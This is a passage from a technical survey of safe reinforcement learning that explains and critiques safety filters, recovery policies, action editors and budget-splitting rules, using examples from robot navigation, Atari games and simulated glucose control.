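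They conclude that safety information transfers well across tasks and that the model is a good starting point for further training. The result fits Ray and colleagues' conjecture that a notion of cost may carry over when the reward changes. However, the robot and its physics stayed the same, and PointButton1 contains dangers that PointGoal1 lacks, including wrong buttons. Transfer in the opposite direction would be harder, because training only on PointGoal1 would include no penalties for wrong buttons.

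The steps-to-cost model also depends on which policies collected its training data. A reckless robot often enters a hazard soon after coming near it, whereas a careful one turns away, so the same state gets different labels. Mani and colleagues train the model on data from many policies so that its predictions depend less on any single one. For algorithms that normally learn only from their current policy, the researchers keep a separate store of past episodes but discard the oldest, so that the predictions stay relevant to current behaviour. After a transfer, a frozen model therefore predicts danger partly from how robots behaved in the old task. A robot with a new goal may approach the same hazards at a different speed or from a different side, and the frozen model can't adjust its predictions.

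## Giving safety to a separate policy or filter

SDQC splits the observation, but a designer can also split the decision between two components. One proposes an action to earn reward, and the other, often called a *shield* or *filter*, accepts, changes or replaces that action before the robot moves. The filter keeps checking actions after deployment, whereas PPO-Lagrangian discards its cost critic after training.

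### One step with a filter

Suppose the wheeled robot is approaching a hazard. Its task policy receives the sensor readings and proposes 0.9 for both wheels, which is nearly full speed. The filter receives the readings and the proposal, and changes the command to −0.3, which brakes the robot. The robot carries out the new command, and the environment returns a reward, a cost and the next readings. The reward trains the task policy, and the cost trains the filter.

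If the training record pairs the reward with the filter's braking command, the task policy learns the value of braking but not that proposing 0.9 in this state leads to braking, so it may keep proposing 0.9. Pairing the reward with the proposed action avoids this by treating the filter as part of the task policy's environment.

The learned designs below split the decision and the training signals between two components, but both components can still use the whole observation. A learned filter can therefore learn the same misleading associations as a single policy.

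### A recovery policy that takes over

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained one policy for the task and another to get out of danger. A *safety critic* decides between them. For each state and proposed action, it estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

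Here $c_t$ is 1 if state $s_t$ breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the first violation. If the estimate $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$, the robot carries out the proposal; otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action. The recovery policy trains only to reduce $Q_{\text{risk}}$ and receives no reward.

The discount controls how early the recovery policy takes over. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a crash that is certain to happen in $k$ steps has a value of $0.8^k$, so the recovery policy takes over seven steps before the crash. With a discount of 0.9, it takes over 15 steps before. A robot that needs ten steps to stop would crash under the first setting, even with a perfect critic.

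The critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues produced these by placing the agent in various spots and steering it towards the nearest obstacle. For a task where a gripper has to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, they supplied 20,000 recorded steps, though 1,000 were enough for good performance. Skipping this early training hurt performance much more than switching off later updates. When the task policy's training data recorded the executed actions instead of the ones it had proposed, it rarely completed the task.

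Recovery RL has no formal guarantee. If the critic were exact and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ were 1, a first action that passed the check would limit the probability of a violation in the whole episode to $\varepsilon$. In practice the critic is an approximation, and the recovery policy must also be able to lower the risk. In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation.

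The main results come from six simulated tasks with ten seeds each. The score is the number of successes plus 1, divided by the number of violations plus 1. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. Recovery RL also scored 3 times higher over three runs on a real surgical-research robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles.

The simulated comparison is unusually direct evidence for separating safety from the task policy, because four of the five safe methods used the same pretrained safety critic. One of the four, like Recovery RL, rejected actions above the risk threshold, but it trained its policy on reward and risk together. However, in the two block-lifting tasks, Recovery RL did well only when its recovery policy planned with a learned model of the environment, so the model may explain part of the advantage there. The score also has no cost limit.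 A robot with 100 successes and 9 violations scores 10.1, while one with 10 successes and no violations scores 11.

### A safety agent that pays to intervene

In Recovery RL, the designer sets the risk threshold for taking over. Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, made the timing something to learn. They set up a game in which a task agent receives the environment's reward and a safety agent receives

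$$-L(s,a) - c\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the safety agent intervenes}],$$

where $L$ is the safety cost and $c$ is a fixed charge. Without the charge, the safety agent would have no reason to hand control back. With a charge of 5, a single intervention that prevents four expected hazard steps isn't worth making, but one that prevents six is.

DESTA therefore has no cost limit $d$, and the designer again has to choose a penalty by hand, this time for interventions. Mguni and colleagues used penalties of 5, 0.5 and 0.1 in their three main tasks. Unlike the fixed penalty for hazard steps, the intervention penalty has the advantage that it doesn't need to be adjusted when the task reward is multiplied by ten, because the safety agent's objective weighs harm against interventions.

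Mguni and colleagues train three networks together, one for task actions, one for safe actions and one for choosing between them. The safe actions are deterministic, so random exploration can't push the robot into a hazard while the safety agent is in control. The paper describes the safety agent as responding to the task agent's proposed action, but the algorithm it prints uses only the state to decide whether to intervene. An agent that followed this algorithm would have to override harmless proposals in any state where the task agent usually chooses badly.

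They prove that, for any fixed task policy, the safety agent's values converge to those of its best response. With linear function approximation, the error is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the smallest error that the chosen features allow, or about seven times with $\gamma = 0.99$. One assumption is that the process generating the data is stationary. Convergence doesn't guarantee zero violations, because the best response may still include some. The proof also doesn't cover the neural networks used in the experiments. Comparing those networks' learned values to decide when to intervene was unstable, so the researchers trained the intervention policy directly.

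In one experiment, an agent crossed a network of one-way paths to reach a goal worth 100 and lost 5 per step. The shortest path ran through a zone where each node had a cost of 100 half the time. DESTA learned the best safe route, worth 70, faster than the other methods, some of which kept using the unsafe zone. It also worked with a conventional shortest-path planner as the task agent, and with a policy that had already learned to ignore safety. DESTA had the lowest costs in a lunar-landing task and a small grid world too, but these problems are much simpler than Safety Gym.

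### Editing the proposed action

Switching between two policies is abrupt, and the recovery policy may throw away useful progress. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, let the safety policy adjust the proposal instead. Their method, SEditor, computes

$$a = \text{clip}(\hat a + 2\,\Delta a),$$

where $\hat a$ is the proposed action, $\Delta a$ is the edit, and clipping keeps the result in the permitted range. If wheel commands run from −1 to 1, an edit of −0.6 turns 0.9 into −0.3. The factor of 2 lets the editor turn full speed forward into full speed backward. When the robot is far from any hazard, the best edit is usually close to zero, which makes it easy to learn.

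The proposing policy trains to maximise the reward value of the edited action. The editor trains to maximise

$$-\max\big(0,\;Q_R(s,\hat a) - Q_R(s,a)\big) - \lambda\,Q_C(s,a),$$

which is minus the reward value lost through the edit, minus the price of the predicted cost. The table shows how the editor would rank three choices with invented values.

| Edit | Reward value | Predicted cost | Editor's score at $\lambda=1$ | At $\lambda=10$ |
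|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | −4 | −40 |
| Slight turn | 4.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −5.5 |
| Full stop | 2 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The editor selects the slight turn when the weight on cost is lower and the full stop when it is higher. So the safety policy still weighs reward against cost, using a learned multiplier as in PPO-Lagrangian, and only the proposing policy ignores cost.

Yu and colleagues set a target of one violation per 2,000 steps, 50 times stricter than the usual Safety Gym limit. They also gave the robot a finer lidar that measures the shapes of objects, because the standard one is too coarse for such a low rate. Their score multiplies two ratios:

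$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{\text{target rate}}{\text{measured rate}}\right)\times\frac{\text{task score}}{\text{task score of unconstrained SAC}}.$$

SEditor scored an average of 1.10 across 12 Safety Gym tasks and two racing tasks, with nine seeds each, compared with 0.11 for FOCOPS and 0.04 for PPO-Lagrangian. The latter two learn only from data collected by their current policy, so the gap partly reflects how quickly they learn. A Lagrangian version of SAC, which scored 0.67, is a fairer comparison because it reuses old data, as SEditor does, and because Yu and colleagues doubled the size of its policy network.

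Separation added little in the task most like the running example and a lot in a harder one. When Point had to reach goals, SEditor scored 1.00 at both levels of difficulty, and the single policy scored 1.00 and 0.94. When Point had to push a box, SEditor scored 1.55 and 1.78, and the single policy scored 0.60 and 0.37. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to exploration, because the editor steers the robot past obstacles that would make a single policy turn back.

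An editor that replaced the proposed action instead of adding to it earned clearly less reward in Safety Gym. In the racing tasks, where a small change in steering can matter a great deal on a bend, measuring the size of an edit by the distance between the proposed and edited actions greatly reduced the return.

SEditor has no guarantee for individual steps or episodes. Its designers say it can meet the limit only asymptotically, and the violation rate sometimes oscillated around the target. They also describe Recovery RL's critic as fixed once the robot starts exploring, but Recovery RL's algorithm updates it during exploration.

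### Moving to the nearest allowed action

Some constraints are known in advance, such as a ban on driving above a certain speed. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, assume that the designer can supply a rule stating which actions are safe in each state. Their agent, RLPD-GX, learns from recorded and new data together. Its learner proposes any action it likes, and a component called the Guardian moves the proposal to the nearest allowed one:

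$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \|a' - a\|^2.$$

PCPO also uses projection, but it projects a whole policy during training, using estimated costs. The Guardian projects each action using a given rule.

The second part of the method is the *guarded backup*. A critic's estimate for one action depends on which action is assumed to come next. The guarded backup considers only allowed next actions, so the estimate never includes reward that the Guardian would have prevented. Cai and colleagues prove that this update is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the difference between any two sets of estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to the best values available under the rule.

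The theorem concerns convergence, and safety depends entirely on the rule. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and at least one allowed action in every state. A rule that only forbids driving into a hazard may fail the last condition, because a robot that is already too close to stop may have no allowed action left. The rule has to forbid the approach earlier, and writing such a rule requires knowing how the robot brakes.

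The formula for the guarded backup subtracts the bonus for randomness that the learning objective adds, so implementing it as printed would penalise exploration. The idea of a "nearest" action is natural for wheel speeds but less so for the Atari games used in the experiments, where the actions are separate joystick moves and button presses.

On 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of practice each, RLPD-GX averaged 3.02 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. RLPD, the method it extends, averaged 2.07, and the best rival 2.69. The medians of RLPD-GX and that rival were almost equal, at 1.25 and 1.23. These scores measure skill at the games, not safety. In a separate safety test on Seaquest, RLPD-GX's median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, against 4,156 for the best alternative. If the Guardian always enforced a complete rule, there would be no violations, so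 the test must have counted some events that the rule did not prevent.

A simpler filter projected actions in the same way but did not protect the critic's updates. It took about as long to reach its first violation, but its game scores collapsed partway through training as the critic's errors grew. A filter can therefore keep an agent's actions safe even when its learning fails.

The evidence needs independent confirmation. RLPD-GX scores 7,245 on Seaquest in one of the paper's tables and 3,062 in another, without explanation. Two figures in the 2025 version have placeholder captions. The later version, *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2026), reports the same Atari average.

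### Forecasting each patient's glucose

In the diabetes study, policies that controlled one simulated patient well did worse on others. Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that forecasts blood glucose, without retraining the policies. What it does depends on the current reading, in milligrams per decilitre:

- Below 60, it makes the agent recommend emergency carbohydrates and blocks insulin.
- From 60 up to 80, it leaves the policy alone, because small forecast errors in this range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.
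- At 80 or above, it takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts the glucose that would follow over a fixed period.

The filter penalises any combination whose forecast drops below 80 or rises above an upper threshold somewhat under 180. The safe range is 70 to 180, so both thresholds leave a margin for error. The filter subtracts the penalty from the logarithm of the action's probability, which makes the action less likely without ruling it out. For example, if a risky dose has a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative has a probability of 0.4, a penalty of 3 reduces the risky dose's probability to about 0.07.

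The forecasting model contains several learned patterns of glucose dynamics. For each new patient, it finds the weighted combination of patterns that best fits that patient's recent data. It can therefore detect signs of insulin sensitivity, which the policy's 14 inputs don't include. In two-hour forecasts, its average error was 2.82, compared with 3.18 for a similar model without this adaptation.

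The table shows how many percentage points of time in the safe range the filter added on unseen patients.

| Method | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.05 | +14.15 | +4.46 |
| CPO | +4.70 | +13.54 | +5.17 |
| RCPO | +6.90 | +12.73 | +0.93 |
| CRPO | +7.83 | +7.96 | +11.80 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.79 | +4.13 | +0.67 |
| FOCOPS | +3.07 | +3.48 | +5.44 |
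| CUP | −0.22 | +4.22 | +3.66 |
| PCPO | −0.14 | +2.00 | +2.92 |

The gains of 13 to 14 points that the study highlights come from type 2 patients with a pump, and most other gains were much smaller. Among type 2 patients without a pump, the filter made glucose more variable under all three methods that use a Lagrange multiplier and gained less than 5 points. A simpler filter with fixed rules often controlled glucose worse than no filter did. Its large insulin corrections pushed glucose too low, and it then recommended food, which started the cycle again.

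Kwon and colleagues attribute the weak results for PCPO and CUP to the poor quality of the original policies. A filter that reweights a policy's own suggestions can't do much if nearly all of those suggestions are bad. This explanation fits PCPO but not CUP, which had the best overall time in range of the eight methods before filtering.

With the filter, CPO kept type 2 patients with a pump in range 95% of the time, more than the 87% it averaged on its training patients across all settings. So the filter may improve control generally, as well as offsetting the change of patient. It also adds information by using a patient's history to adapt its forecasts. A single policy given the same forecasts might also have improved, but the published comparison doesn't test this.

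### When the forecast is wrong

The filter's theorem requires that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the model does not overestimate glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ at any point in the forecast. The filter's lower threshold is set at $70+\varepsilon$, so if a forecast stays above the threshold and the error is at most $\varepsilon$, the real glucose stays above 70. With a threshold of 80, the margin $\varepsilon$ is 10.

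This guarantee covers only one forecast for one action. The agent acts again five minutes later, and even twelve separate two-hour periods with $\alpha = 1\%$ could add up to a 12% chance of low glucose in a day. The theorem also doesn't cover penalised actions that the policy still chooses, or the range from 60 to 80, where the filter is off.

Forecast errors may also be concentrated among the actions that pass the filter. An action that would take glucose down to 65 passes only if the forecast is at least 15 too high. Suppose 1% of all forecasts are too high by more than the margin, and the filter passes one action in ten. If all the actions with those forecasts pass, they make up 10% of the permitted actions.

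The assumption can also fail altogether when conditions differ from the forecasting model's training data. If a new patient responds to insulin unlike any combination of the learned patterns, the model may overestimate glucose by 25. A forecast low of 85 then passes the check while the real glucose falls to 60. The theorem no longer applies, and the filter gives no warning. Kwon and colleagues name unannounced meals and acute stress as events that could invalidate the forecasts. Other filters use adaptive conformal prediction to adjust their margin according to recent forecast errors, but their formal guarantees often don't extend to changed dynamics either.

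Adapting to a hidden property also takes data. A filter that estimates friction from the robot's braking can slow the robot well before the next hazard if the robot has just braked on an empty stretch of wet floor, but the estimate comes too late if the robot first brakes beside a hazard.

### Turning a budget into limits on single decisions

These filters check one action at a time, whereas a CMDP limits a total over many actions. Yu and colleagues state their target per step but apply it to the average rate, so a single step can still exceed it. To enforce a budget action by action, a filter needs a rule for dividing the budget among actions.

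Dividing the budget evenly across steps is safe but wasteful. A budget of 25 hazard steps over 1,000 steps becomes an expected cost of at most 0.025 per step. The filter then rejects any action with more than a 2.5% chance of entering a hazard, even when the robot has used none of its budget and crossing a hazard for four steps would save a long detour.

A filter could instead track how much of the cost limit remains. Suppose the limit on the expected total cost is 5 and the robot comes to three short cuts in a row. Each has a cost of 10 half the time and zero otherwise, so its expected cost is 5. The robot can always take a zero-cost detour instead, but it takes every short cut that the filter permits.

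| Rule for permitting a short cut | Short cuts permitted | Expected total cost | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the budget evenly among the three | none | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost within the remaining budget; subtract the actual cost | all, until one goes badly | 8.75 | 10 |
| Expected cost within the remaining budget; subtract the expected cost | the first | 5 | 10 |
| Highest possible cost within the remaining budget; subtract the actual cost | none | 0 | 0 |

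The second rule looks reasonable but breaks the limit. After a lucky short cut, the robot still has its whole budget and gambles again, whereas an unlucky one can't be undone. Subtracting the expected cost, whatever happens, fixes this. If $b_t$ is the remaining allowance and $\bar C(s_t,a)$ the expected cost of an action, the filter permits the action when

$$\bar C(s_t,a) \le b_t, \qquad\text{and then sets}\qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - \bar C(s_t,a), \qquad b_0 = d.$$

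The expected costs along any path then add up to at most $d$, so the expected total cost is also at most $d$. The last rule in the table enforces a stricter requirement, that every episode stay within the budget, which Sauté RL is also designed to meet.

The calculation depends on accurate cost estimates and assumes that a zero-cost action is always available. If some later stretch has an unavoidable cost, the filter must reserve enough of the budget to cover it. To estimate that amount, it needs a model of the environment or a cost critic that looks ahead, and either may be wrong on a new floor.

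Even a correct filter can forbid behaviour that the original limit allows. A filter that checks each trip against the limit always sends the robot down the slow route at the junction. To match the best CMDP policy, the filter would have to permit the fast route at random, or share one budget across many trips.

### When the filter blocks the way

A filter can also prevent the robot from finishing its task. In the earlier example of a goal behind a U-shaped row of hazards, the filter would stop the robot at the closed end every time the task policy drove it towards the goal.

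A task policy that trains together with the filter can learn the detour if it explores far enough to find the open end, but a policy that trained without the filter and no longer learns can't. Yu and colleagues say that a pretrained proposing policy must keep learning alongside their editor, because the editor changes the effect of its actions. DESTA can add safety to a finished policy, but its safety agent must then find the detour itself, with no reward for reaching the goal.
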